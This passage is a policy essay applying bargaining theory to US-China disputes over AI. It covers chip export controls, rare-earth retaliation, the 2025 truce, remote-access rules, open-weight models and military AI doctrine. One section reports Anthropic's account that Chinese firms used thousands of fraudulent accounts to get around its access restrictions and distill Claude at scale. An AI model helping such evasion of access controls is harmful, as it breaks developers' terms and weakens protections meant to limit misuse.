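In that case, *k* should vary with how AI is used. It should be close to zero for a model that helps Chinese hospitals read X-rays, and much higher for one that helps the Chinese navy find submarines. American fears of military use are more plausible for AI than in Grieco's cases, which involved trade between allies. But many AI systems have both civilian and military uses, so negotiators could not always tell which value of *k* applied.

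Beliefs about the future of AI can raise *k* in every area. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American chip controls, describes a common view in Washington that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who holds this view has reason to oppose almost any Chinese progress that might speed up general AI, including progress in medicine. The essay calls the outcome speculative in both timing and effect, but the belief can block an agreement whether or not it is true. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he shares at least part of this belief.

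Some scholars reject the distinction between absolute and relative gains altogether. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses the 1993 border agreement between China and India as an example. The agreement reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed after 1962. India got less than it wanted, and later goodwill did not change how the two countries had divided the territory. Chinese officials might likewise regard an AI agreement that left the American lead in place as a loss, even if they valued the reduced danger.

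The number of competitors also affects whether a government will accept a deal that benefits a rival more. Among many roughly equal states, a government that refuses a useful deal with one rival may fall behind the others, so it has a reason to accept such a deal. The United States and China have less reason to do so because third countries are far behind them both.

### Misread intentions

Governments know more about their own strength and plans than their rivals do. They could avoid many disputes by sharing this information, but they have reasons to lie. A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep an advantage. In Fearon's 1995 account, war can result when governments have both private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

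He shows why talking may not help. If a state loses nothing by announcing which interests it would fight for, it will always say whatever is likely to reduce the other side's demands. The other side knows this and ignores the announcement, so the risk of war stays the same.

German leaders reasoned this way in July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect because Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

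A country can also harm itself by offering honest proof. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved. Explaining this might have won them concessions, but it would have revealed how they planned to fight.

AI gives governments similar reasons to bluff and to keep secrets. Officials might exaggerate their models' abilities to attract foreign customers, or understate them to avoid controls. Trump's claim to lead the world in superintelligence was easy to make whether or not it was true, so Chinese officials could learn little from it. He could prove that an American model was good at cyberattacks by demonstrating an attack, but that might show China which weakness to repair.

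A signal is more convincing if a bluffing government would be unwilling to send it. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, building weapons and signing alliances. They are informative because they are expensive or dangerous, which also means they can make war more likely. An AI equivalent might be letting foreign inspectors into a large data centre. A government with a secret training run would hesitate to do that, but so would an honest one that wanted to protect its companies' trade secrets. A refusal would therefore be weak evidence of cheating.

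The Cairo Review's essay warns that each government's belief about who is ahead may matter more than who actually is. A government that wrongly thought its rival was close to a decisive breakthrough might take risks it would otherwise reject, including an attack on data centres. No government has done this over AI, so the warning rests on reasoning about incentives.

Better translation does little to help when a minister understands the question and has a reason to give a false answer.

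### A deal that one side may break later

Two governments can understand each other perfectly and still fail to agree because of a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides now but one expects the other to break it after growing stronger. The problem is greatest when they are bargaining over a source of power.

Fearon's example is the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more concessions. Both governments wanted to avoid the war that followed.

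Advanced chips could cause the same difficulty. The United States might sell chips to China in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. Once China had the chips, it could train better models, and Washington would have less leverage if Beijing then turned the inspectors away. If China instead accepted a training limit first, American companies might use the time to strengthen their position, and Washington could then demand further concessions.

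Trading chips for inspections in small instalments can help. Fearon notes that strategic territory causes war in his model only when the smallest possible transfer produces a sudden, large change in military strength. If each batch of chips made only a small difference, the United States could stop deliveries as soon as China blocked an inspection and would have lost little. Instalments would fail if one more batch let China build a system that rapidly improved itself. Nobody knows how much computing power that would take, or whether it would happen at all.

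In his 1998 article, Fearon treats concern about relative gains as a commitment problem too. If China could credibly promise never to use its gains from an agreement against the United States, Washington would have much less reason to object to those gains. No outside authority can enforce such a promise today. An enforcement body might make it more believable, provided both governments expected it to act even against a member that had grown stronger.

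Where a deal does not change the balance of power much, the threat of retaliation may be enough to sustain it. Fearon models this as a repeated game. A state that cheats gains until the other side detects it and responds, after which cooperation ends for good. The state has no incentive to cheat if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* − *n*) / (*a* − *z*)]

Here *z* is the state's yearly payoff from keeping the deal, *a* is its payoff from cheating undetected, and *n* is its payoff with no agreement. The other side takes Δ years to detect and respond to cheating, *r* is the rate at which the state discounts future payoffs, and ln is the natural logarithm. (Fearon writes *n* as a cost, which gives the same condition.) A deal is easier to keep if cheating is detected quickly and brings little gain, the deal is valuable, and leaders care about the future.

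In the worked example, undetected cheating is worth 5 a year to either government, and both discount the future at 10% a year. Under the training limit, the United States receives 2 a year, so it would keep the deal only if China could detect and respond to cheating within about 2.9 years. China receives 4 a year and would keep the deal even if detection and response took almost 14 years. The government with the worse deal is therefore much more tempted to cheat. If both received 3 a year, each would keep the deal as long as detection and response took no more than about 6.9 years, so a more equal agreement could survive with slower inspections.

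These periods are probably too long for AI. The model assumes that payoffs stay the same from year to year and that retaliation works as well later as it does now. But AI advances so quickly that even a few months of secret training might give a government a lead that retaliation could not undo.

### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

According to Fearon, making governments care more about the future, as is usually advised, makes a deal easier to enforce but also makes hard bargaining more tempting. Enforcement is easier because governments are more afraid of losing a good arrangement. But if an agreement is likely to last for decades, a government also has good reason to spend a few years holding out for better terms.

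Fearon models the negotiation as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede. In the worked example, a government loses 1 a year while it waits, because having no agreement is worth 1 a year less to it than its less favoured rule. If its rival concedes, the government gains an extra 2 a year for as long as the rule lasts. The table applies Fearon's formulas to these payoffs.

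| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection delay before the US would cheat on the training limit | Average wait for an agreement if neither side concedes at once |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 11.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 2.9 years | 10 years |

More patient governments can keep an agreement under weaker inspection, but they take about three times as long to reach one. The direction of these two effects matters more than their exact size.

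The result depends partly on Fearon's assumption that only two deals are possible. In standard models, negotiators who have full information and can propose any compromise usually agree at once. But when each side is unsure what the other would accept, negotiations can drag on even if there are many ways to divide the benefits. A government can then use delay to show that it does not need the deal.

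The early Cold War fits this account fairly well. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not indefinitely match American military output, and he thought the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that the United States was holding out for better terms despite the cost of the arms race. He offers it as a preliminary case, not a full test.

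Governments behaved the same way in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. They made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. Once they believed the deadline was real, they had less to gain from waiting.

When monitoring is poor, governments may expect that nobody could enforce a deal, which gives them little reason to negotiate seriously. They may issue vague declarations, discuss how monitoring might work or not talk at all. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory because it expected the inspectors to spy. In the 1960s reconnaissance satellites made it possible to check some limits on missiles from a distance, and the American and Soviet governments then argued mainly about which missiles to count and who would give up more. Better ways to inspect AI could likewise make talks more serious and arguments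 over terms more intense.

Governments would bargain harder over the rules of a strong, permanent enforcement body because they would have to live with those rules for longer. In talks among many states, the threat of exclusion can speed up agreement. When negotiations with Britain over the Single European Act stalled, France and Germany threatened to create a free trade area between themselves. A similar threat would be weak against the United States or China, because a rule that left out either country would have a large gap.

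### What the models leave out

These models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Fearon does this to see whether war could happen even between rational, unified states, and he does not claim that real governments are like that. The payoff of 2 for the United States in the worked example leaves out a conflict inside the country. A training limit would impose large losses on a few AI companies and spread its safety benefits across the whole population, so the companies would have more reason to lobby than most of the people who benefited.

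Domestic politics can also keep governments from dividing something that could otherwise be shared. A dispute over who would take the Spanish throne helped cause the 1870 war between France and Prussia. In principle, two candidates could have taken turns as king, but nobody at home would have accepted it. A president who has promised "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in AI may find an agreement on equal terms hard to defend, even if his advisers think it is good for the country.

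Elections affect how much leaders value the future. A president who expects to leave office soon may care little about benefits ten years away, and a successor may abandon an agreement. By Fearon's reasoning, this would make a deal easier to reach but harder to trust.

Models of private information don't cover all the mistakes leaders make. Two teams of experts can study the same test results and disagree about what an AI system can do. Fearon suspects that such limits on human judgment may explain more disagreements about military power than secret information does. He knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of winning a war because their opponent stood firm in a crisis, although fully rational leaders sometimes should.

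Even a complete account of the incentives would not predict when talks would fail. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed on heads. The four routes to dispute can help identify which AI negotiations are in danger, but not which of those will break down.

Companies, which influence what governments want, may be the most important omission for AI. Anthropic, for example, has argued for strict controls on chip exports to China, while the controls have cost Nvidia sales. Companies can also break a deal that their government intends to keep. Drezner, who studied economic sanctions imposed by groups of states, found that cooperation failed mainly through poor enforcement, as private traders evaded the sanctions and some governments backed out. Bargaining over the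 terms did little damage. These findings directly challenge Fearon's emphasis on bargaining.

An AI agreement could fail in the same way. If a Chinese company secretly trained a model on rented chips in another country, the United States might conclude that Beijing had cheated and retaliate. If the Chinese government had not known about the training run, it might see the retaliation as the first violation.

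## Disputes over chips, models and foreign markets

The American government wants to decide who can use the most advanced AI chips and models, and on what terms. The Chinese government calls for open access to them. It also wants Chinese companies to win customers abroad and stop depending on American chips, so it does not always accept access when it is offered.

American and Chinese officials openly disagreed in November 2026, after Washington tightened its chip rules again. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House of Representatives committee on China, said America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries,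 according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Each government controls something the other needs. American companies design the leading AI chips. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It also dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and electronics.

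### The subsidiaries rule and the rare-earth controls

On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to subsidiaries. Under the new rule, any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted companies automatically faced the same restrictions as its owners. BIS added their holdings together, so the rule covered a firm owned 30% by one blacklisted company and 20% by another. When BIS later suspended the rule for a year, it estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that exporters would submit 245 fewer licence applications. This small figure excludes sales that exporters would have abandoned without applying.

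China responded on 9 October, when its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese permit to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1% or more of their value. For example, a $100 magnet made in Japan would need a permit if it contained ten cents' worth of Chinese rare earths. The controls also covered sputtering targets, the blocks of material that chipmakers use to coat wafers with thin films. According to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), the ministry would in principle refuse permits for foreign military users and for companies on its own control lists, including subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a listed company.

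China had copied the American 50% ownership test and Washington's long-standing claim, made about chips, that it could control foreign-made goods because of what they contain. A scheme this detailed probably took longer than nine days to prepare, so the American rule may have affected its timing more than its content.

The exchange began before September. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for President Biden's expansion of American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China put controls on seven rare earths (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Each government could therefore describe its latest step as a response to the other's.

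### The truce

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend its October controls, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. The United States would cut some tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend the subsidiaries rule for a year. The American concessions listed by the White House did not include relaxing its controls on AI chips.

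China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium and similar materials to American users. The White House overstated this promise by calling it the "de facto removal" of all the controls China had imposed since 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, told VOA a year later that China had suspended only the restrictions aimed specifically at the United States. Its general licensing rules and its ban on exports to American military users remained.

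Both governments had suspended their strongest measures without repealing them. The American subsidiaries rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted. Suspending the measures rather than repealing them made the deal easier to accept, because each side could quickly restore its own if the other cheated. It also gave both sides a recurring deadline at which to threaten to do so.

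### The H200 sales

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, provided the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was a generation older than Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell series, which remained banned. The Commerce Department put the change into effect in January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which told officials to judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

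Washington set the conditions to protect American chip supplies and its advantage over China. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States. According to the text in the Federal Register, exporters also had to show that they would not divert factory capacity from American orders, and buyers had to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The volume limit would preserve an American advantage in the number of these chips even if every licence were approved.

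Beijing was slow to accept the H200. According to press reports in January 2026, Chinese customs officers told importers that the chip was not allowed into the country, and officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month Beijing reportedly approved a first batch. The delay makes more sense if Chinese officials wanted to protect demand for domestic chips as well as gain access to American technology, although they may have been bargaining for better American chips.

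Trump has since suggested that China could buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. His administration seems willing to sell China almost any chip that is old enough.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Controls on shipments do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute expected smuggling to add another 7% by the end of 2027. The article also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their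 latest models on banned Blackwell chips. DePue made the claim in a social media post, which is weak evidence for such a specific accusation.

BIS released a rule against remote access on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

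For 16-bit calculations, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A company using that much computing power for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1/250 of what the Colossus supercomputer could do in the same time. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power to adapt models and run services, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model from scratch. BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, which makes it harder to split a large training run between sites.

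The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exemption may make diversion easier to police, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage, since an American cloud company in Malaysia can get chips more easily than its Malaysian competitor.

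Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not. A data-centre operator challenging the rule could cite both facts.

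### China's protest and what followed

China's commerce and foreign ministries protested against the US rule on 17 November. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Long-arm jurisdiction is the use of one country's law outside its borders. China had claimed the same power over Japanese magnets 13 months earlier, which weakens its objection.

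By 25 November Beijing had not retaliated. It could easily have done so by letting its suspension of the gallium ban expire, as it was due to within days. Instead, on 24 November the commerce ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets.

China's restraint is poor evidence that it accepts the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while American agencies decided what they wanted, and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce and retained "a re-escalation switch". Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis before the Communist Party's 2027 congress.

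Short extensions have kept the rest of the truce in place. On 9 November China renewed its suspension of the wider rare-earth controls for two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China did the same for its controls on 16 American organisations. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the United States' subsidiaries rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

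Both governments have also taken smaller hostile steps during the truce. In June 2026 China added 10 American companies to its export control list and restricted government purchases from 46 (Seth, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*, 2026). On 25 November Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned it could double the rate. China's commerce ministry reserved the right to take "necessary measures" (The Standard, *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs*, 2026).

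The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, could provoke a much stronger reaction from China. The bill would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such measures would probably be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. Bans on chips make China buy or build substitutes, and a ban on the equipment would make those substitutes harder to build.

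On 12 November Moolenaar and two other House chairmen asked for the MATCH Act and three other chip bills to be included in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. Proposals before Congress would also let legislators review licences for chip sales to China and have the Commerce Department track chips after export, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). If Congress passed them, the president would have less freedom to trade away chip controls in a later agreement with Xi.

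### Distillation

Chinese companies can also gain from American models without obtaining more chips. They can do this through *distillation*, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

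In February 2026 OpenAI told Moolenaar's committee that DeepSeek was copying American models through distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, data about the requests and similar evidence. It also said the accounts focused on valuable skills such as coding and using software tools.

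This is fairly specific evidence that somebody was collecting answers on a large scale, but outsiders cannot check who it was without Anthropic's records. It is weaker evidence of how much the Chinese models improved. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens. Developers train large models on more than 10 trillion, so this is far too little to build one from scratch. It could still help considerably in the last stages of training, when developers use a much smaller set of good examples to teach a model to reason and complete tasks.

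Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the three companies and already supported chip controls. It cited the campaigns as a further reason for those controls, arguing that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips.

The White House took up the complaint in April 2026, when its science office accused organisations based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. Chinese officials rejected the accusation as groundless and said that China protects intellectual property, without addressing the account data. Chinese developers could also point out that American companies trained their models on a great deal of writing without the writers' consent.

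Distillation would cause commercial disputes even if all the companies were American. It also causes disputes between governments because the American lead depends partly on Chinese companies being unable to reproduce American models cheaply. Distillation also weakens any rule based on a compute threshold, since it lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less training of its own.

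### Open-weight models

Open release wins China users abroad and lets foreign developers improve Chinese models for free. It also partly avoids the chip controls. If a Malaysian manufacturer downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on its own Nvidia chips, Alibaba has not rented any computing power, so the November rule's limit on serving Chinese companies would not normally apply. However, Alibaba still needs chips to train the next version.

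Some people in Washington see the popularity of Chinese models as a threat. They worry that the models could contain hidden weaknesses, spread the Chinese government's political restrictions or make foreign companies dependent on Chinese developers. Free models also take customers from American companies that charge for access.

In October 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and another case of stretching the concept of national security too far (People's Daily, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). According to Singh, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory said developers there feared Washington would go further and restrict or ban Chinese open-weight models.

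The security case for a ban depends on how people use the model. Someone who types a secret into a service hosted in China sends it to a Chinese company. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own isolated computers avoids this risk, although the model could still write insecure code or give slanted answers. A general ban would also be hard to enforce, because people can copy the model's files. It would probably mainly affect businesses and cloud providers that could not risk breaking the law.

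### The contest for third countries

Washington is trying to supply other countries with American AI while keeping the same products from China. Under an order Trump signed in July 2025, the American AI Exports Program invites groups of companies to offer the complete AI packages that the Action Plan called for, and federal agencies can help finance them. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica to secure the minerals, factories and energy that such packages depend on.

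China is competing with free models and Xi's offers of training. A poor country can download a Chinese model and start using it without asking Beijing for a licence. A complete American package may be more capable, but it leaves the buyer dependent on continued American permission.

The November rule made that dependence visible. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel have all signed the Pax Silica declaration, but companies in Singapore now need a licence for advanced chips unless they qualify for the American exemption. The Emirates face a licence requirement with an exception for preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Israeli chip designers can no longer qualify for one of the easier routes to getting their chips made. Commerce has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister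 has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which should help American officials trace chips and may reassure them enough to keep approving sales.

American limits on foreign access to AI models have been less consistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licensing system that covered chips and the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it. The November 2026 rule, which tightened restrictions on chips, formally abolished most of the system, including the control on model weights.

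Companies have also set their own limits on who can use their models. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations. The launch partners it named were all American. Anthropic had a reasonable safety motive, since criminals could use the same skill. But a foreign bank outside the group had to defend itself without a tool that its American competitor JPMorgan Chase could use. Trump's voluntary testing procedure for frontier models could make such staged releases more common.

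### Different aims or ordinary rivalry

Most of these disputes come from aims the two governments share. The chip and mineral controls are the clearest case, as each government restricts exports to the other's military and wants its own industry to be secure. The dispute over distillation is largely commercial. The contest for third countries resembles older competition over telephone networks and aircraft, in which governments supported their own exporters for profit and influence.

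The difference in aims matters more in two cases. First, China's government censors political content, so a foreign user who adopts a Chinese model may also adopt some of those restrictions. Second, the American goal of unchallenged dominance makes Chinese progress a loss for the United States even where it poses no specific threat. If Washington wanted only to keep AI out of Chinese weapons, it would have less reason to limit how many H200 chips a Chinese e-commerce company could buy. American officials would answer, with some justification, that they cannot tell which chips the military will end up using.

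Domestic politics affected the timing of the November rule. It came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department was under attack for acting too slowly, and in an unusual step, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. Huang returned to his job within about two weeks, after Trump lobbied for him. Chinese officials would have struggled to infer a settled American strategy from these events.

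### Do the controls work?

Supporters of chip controls argue that if China has fewer chips, its companies will take longer to build dangerous systems, its military will have less computing power, and American companies will have time to test their models more carefully without being overtaken. The demand for rented and smuggled chips suggests that the controls do constrain Chinese companies, which would hardly take the trouble to get them if domestic chips were as good.

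But a lot of computing power gets past the controls. By the same Institute for Progress estimates, renting and smuggling would have supplied almost 40% of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 without the new rule. Extra time also improves safety only if someone uses it for that purpose. Trump has rejected calls to slow down because he wants to protect the American lead, so the controls currently do more to preserve that lead than to promote caution.

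U.S. export controls also have a mixed record as leverage. In the truce, Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule and China suspended its October rare-earth controls. That returned both sides roughly to where they had been in September 2025, so the rule gained the United States little. The Straits Times concludes that China's mineral controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. The H200 might have given the United States more leverage, but Trump allowed its sale to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. As far as is publicly known, he did not get any Chinese commitment on AI safety in return.

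Critics argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance by giving domestic chipmakers a protected market. Huang, whose company would profit, has long said that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. The usual reasoning is that Chinese developers who build on American hardware will find it hard to switch. But China's aim of self-reliance is older than the 2022 controls, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 even when Washington offered it. Looser controls would therefore probably not end China's effort to develop its own chips, though they might reduce its urgency and funding.

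The critics have a stronger case against controls that cover chips but let China buy the equipment to make its own. The MATCH Act is meant to close that gap, but it could lead China to restrict mineral exports again. Those restrictions would have the same weakness as the American controls, because they would give other countries more reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China, which American officials are already urging them to do.

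## Disputes over military AI

American officials defend the chip controls partly by saying that Chinese forces might use the chips. Chinese officials can see the controls as an attempt to keep their army weak. This kind of dispute can get worse even if neither government wants a war.

### The security dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which points out that a country that builds a navy alarms its neighbours, whereas a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but that fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. British ministers correctly saw Germany's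 new navy as a weapon aimed at them, but often overlooked Germany's reasons for fear.

The security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Because forts cannot be used to invade, peaceful governments can recognise each other if forts are enough to protect them, and a neighbour that starts buying heavy mobile guns reveals its plans early.

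Unlike a fort, most AI infrastructure has no single purpose that a rival can identify by looking at it. The same chips and engineers can train a model to read hospital X-rays one month and drone footage the next, without any change visible from outside the data centre. Jervis notes that a rival's new transport links cause more alarm if they have no commercial value, because then they can only be for military use. Almost every data centre has commercial value, so a rival can infer very little about military plans from the construction of one. Rivals may also get less warning of military AI than of tanks, which take years to build and deploy. An army that has already tested a commercial model on its own networks could put a better version into service quickly.

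The American government has treated Anthropic's models as both a military danger and a military asset. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company that export controls covered its two most advanced Claude models, reportedly because officials feared that Chinese or Russian forces might obtain them. Anthropic disabled access to both models worldwide. Meanwhile, the NSA kept using the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, according to American press reports collected in Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

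It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. But Jervis observes that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and cyberattacks often depend on it because a secret flaw loses its value once the victim fixes it.

The security dilemma explains only part of the rivalry if Qi Haotian is right that each government also wants to shift the military balance in its favour.

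### What the United States is doing

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. He ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced commercial models available to their staff "without delay", and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. One of his reasons was that competitors had kept deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight.

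Chinese planners could now cite NSPM-11 as a reason for their own programmes. The Fudan analysis, an academic work and not official policy, predicts that when one country speeds up its military use of AI, others will feel pressure to catch up. It adds that each country knows little about how its competitors deploy AI or how much human oversight they keep.

Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum with a similar gap in its reasoning. Its author weighed what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway near the Persian-Afghan border, and recommended building, but never considered that neither might build. Trump likewise gave no instruction in the public text of NSPM-11 to explore mutual restraint with China, although a memorandum about adopting technology is not the obvious place for such an instruction.

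Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That wording does not require a person to approve each strike, and neither does NSPM-11. Trump requires AI systems to be "controllable", which he defines as able to be monitored and corrected as needed. Drones that choose their own targets might meet that definition if an officer could watch them and call them back. Commanders remain responsible for the results. Trump put sensitive matters in a classified annex, so foreign governments cannot tell from the public text how strict the rules are.

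He also wanted to stop AI companies from imposing their own limits. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, insisted that the military be allowed to use them for anything the Pentagon considered lawful. He tried to label the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal court blocked the designation. Under NSPM-11, agencies must now make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. An administration that rejected limits from an American supplier may not welcome them from an international body. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic's terms would have restricted only American forces, while a treaty would also restrict China's.

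In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct operations across the army, navy and other services. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will also set up its own component. Senior officers' careers and budgets will then depend on autonomous weapons, which would make it harder to win support in Washington for a later agreement to give the weapons up.

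### What China is doing

Xi has told his armed forces to speed up "intelligentization", but China has published much less than the United States about how its military may use AI. It has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The main Chinese texts on limits to military AI are papers that its diplomats wrote for the United Nations. In a 2021 position paper, they urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. This position suits a country with fewer advanced chips than its rival, but China may still hold it sincerely.

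China proposed a definition of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in 2022. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human involvement throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn beyond what its makers expected. A drone with a working recall command would fall outside the definition. Since few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop, China could support a ban on these terms and give up almost nothing.

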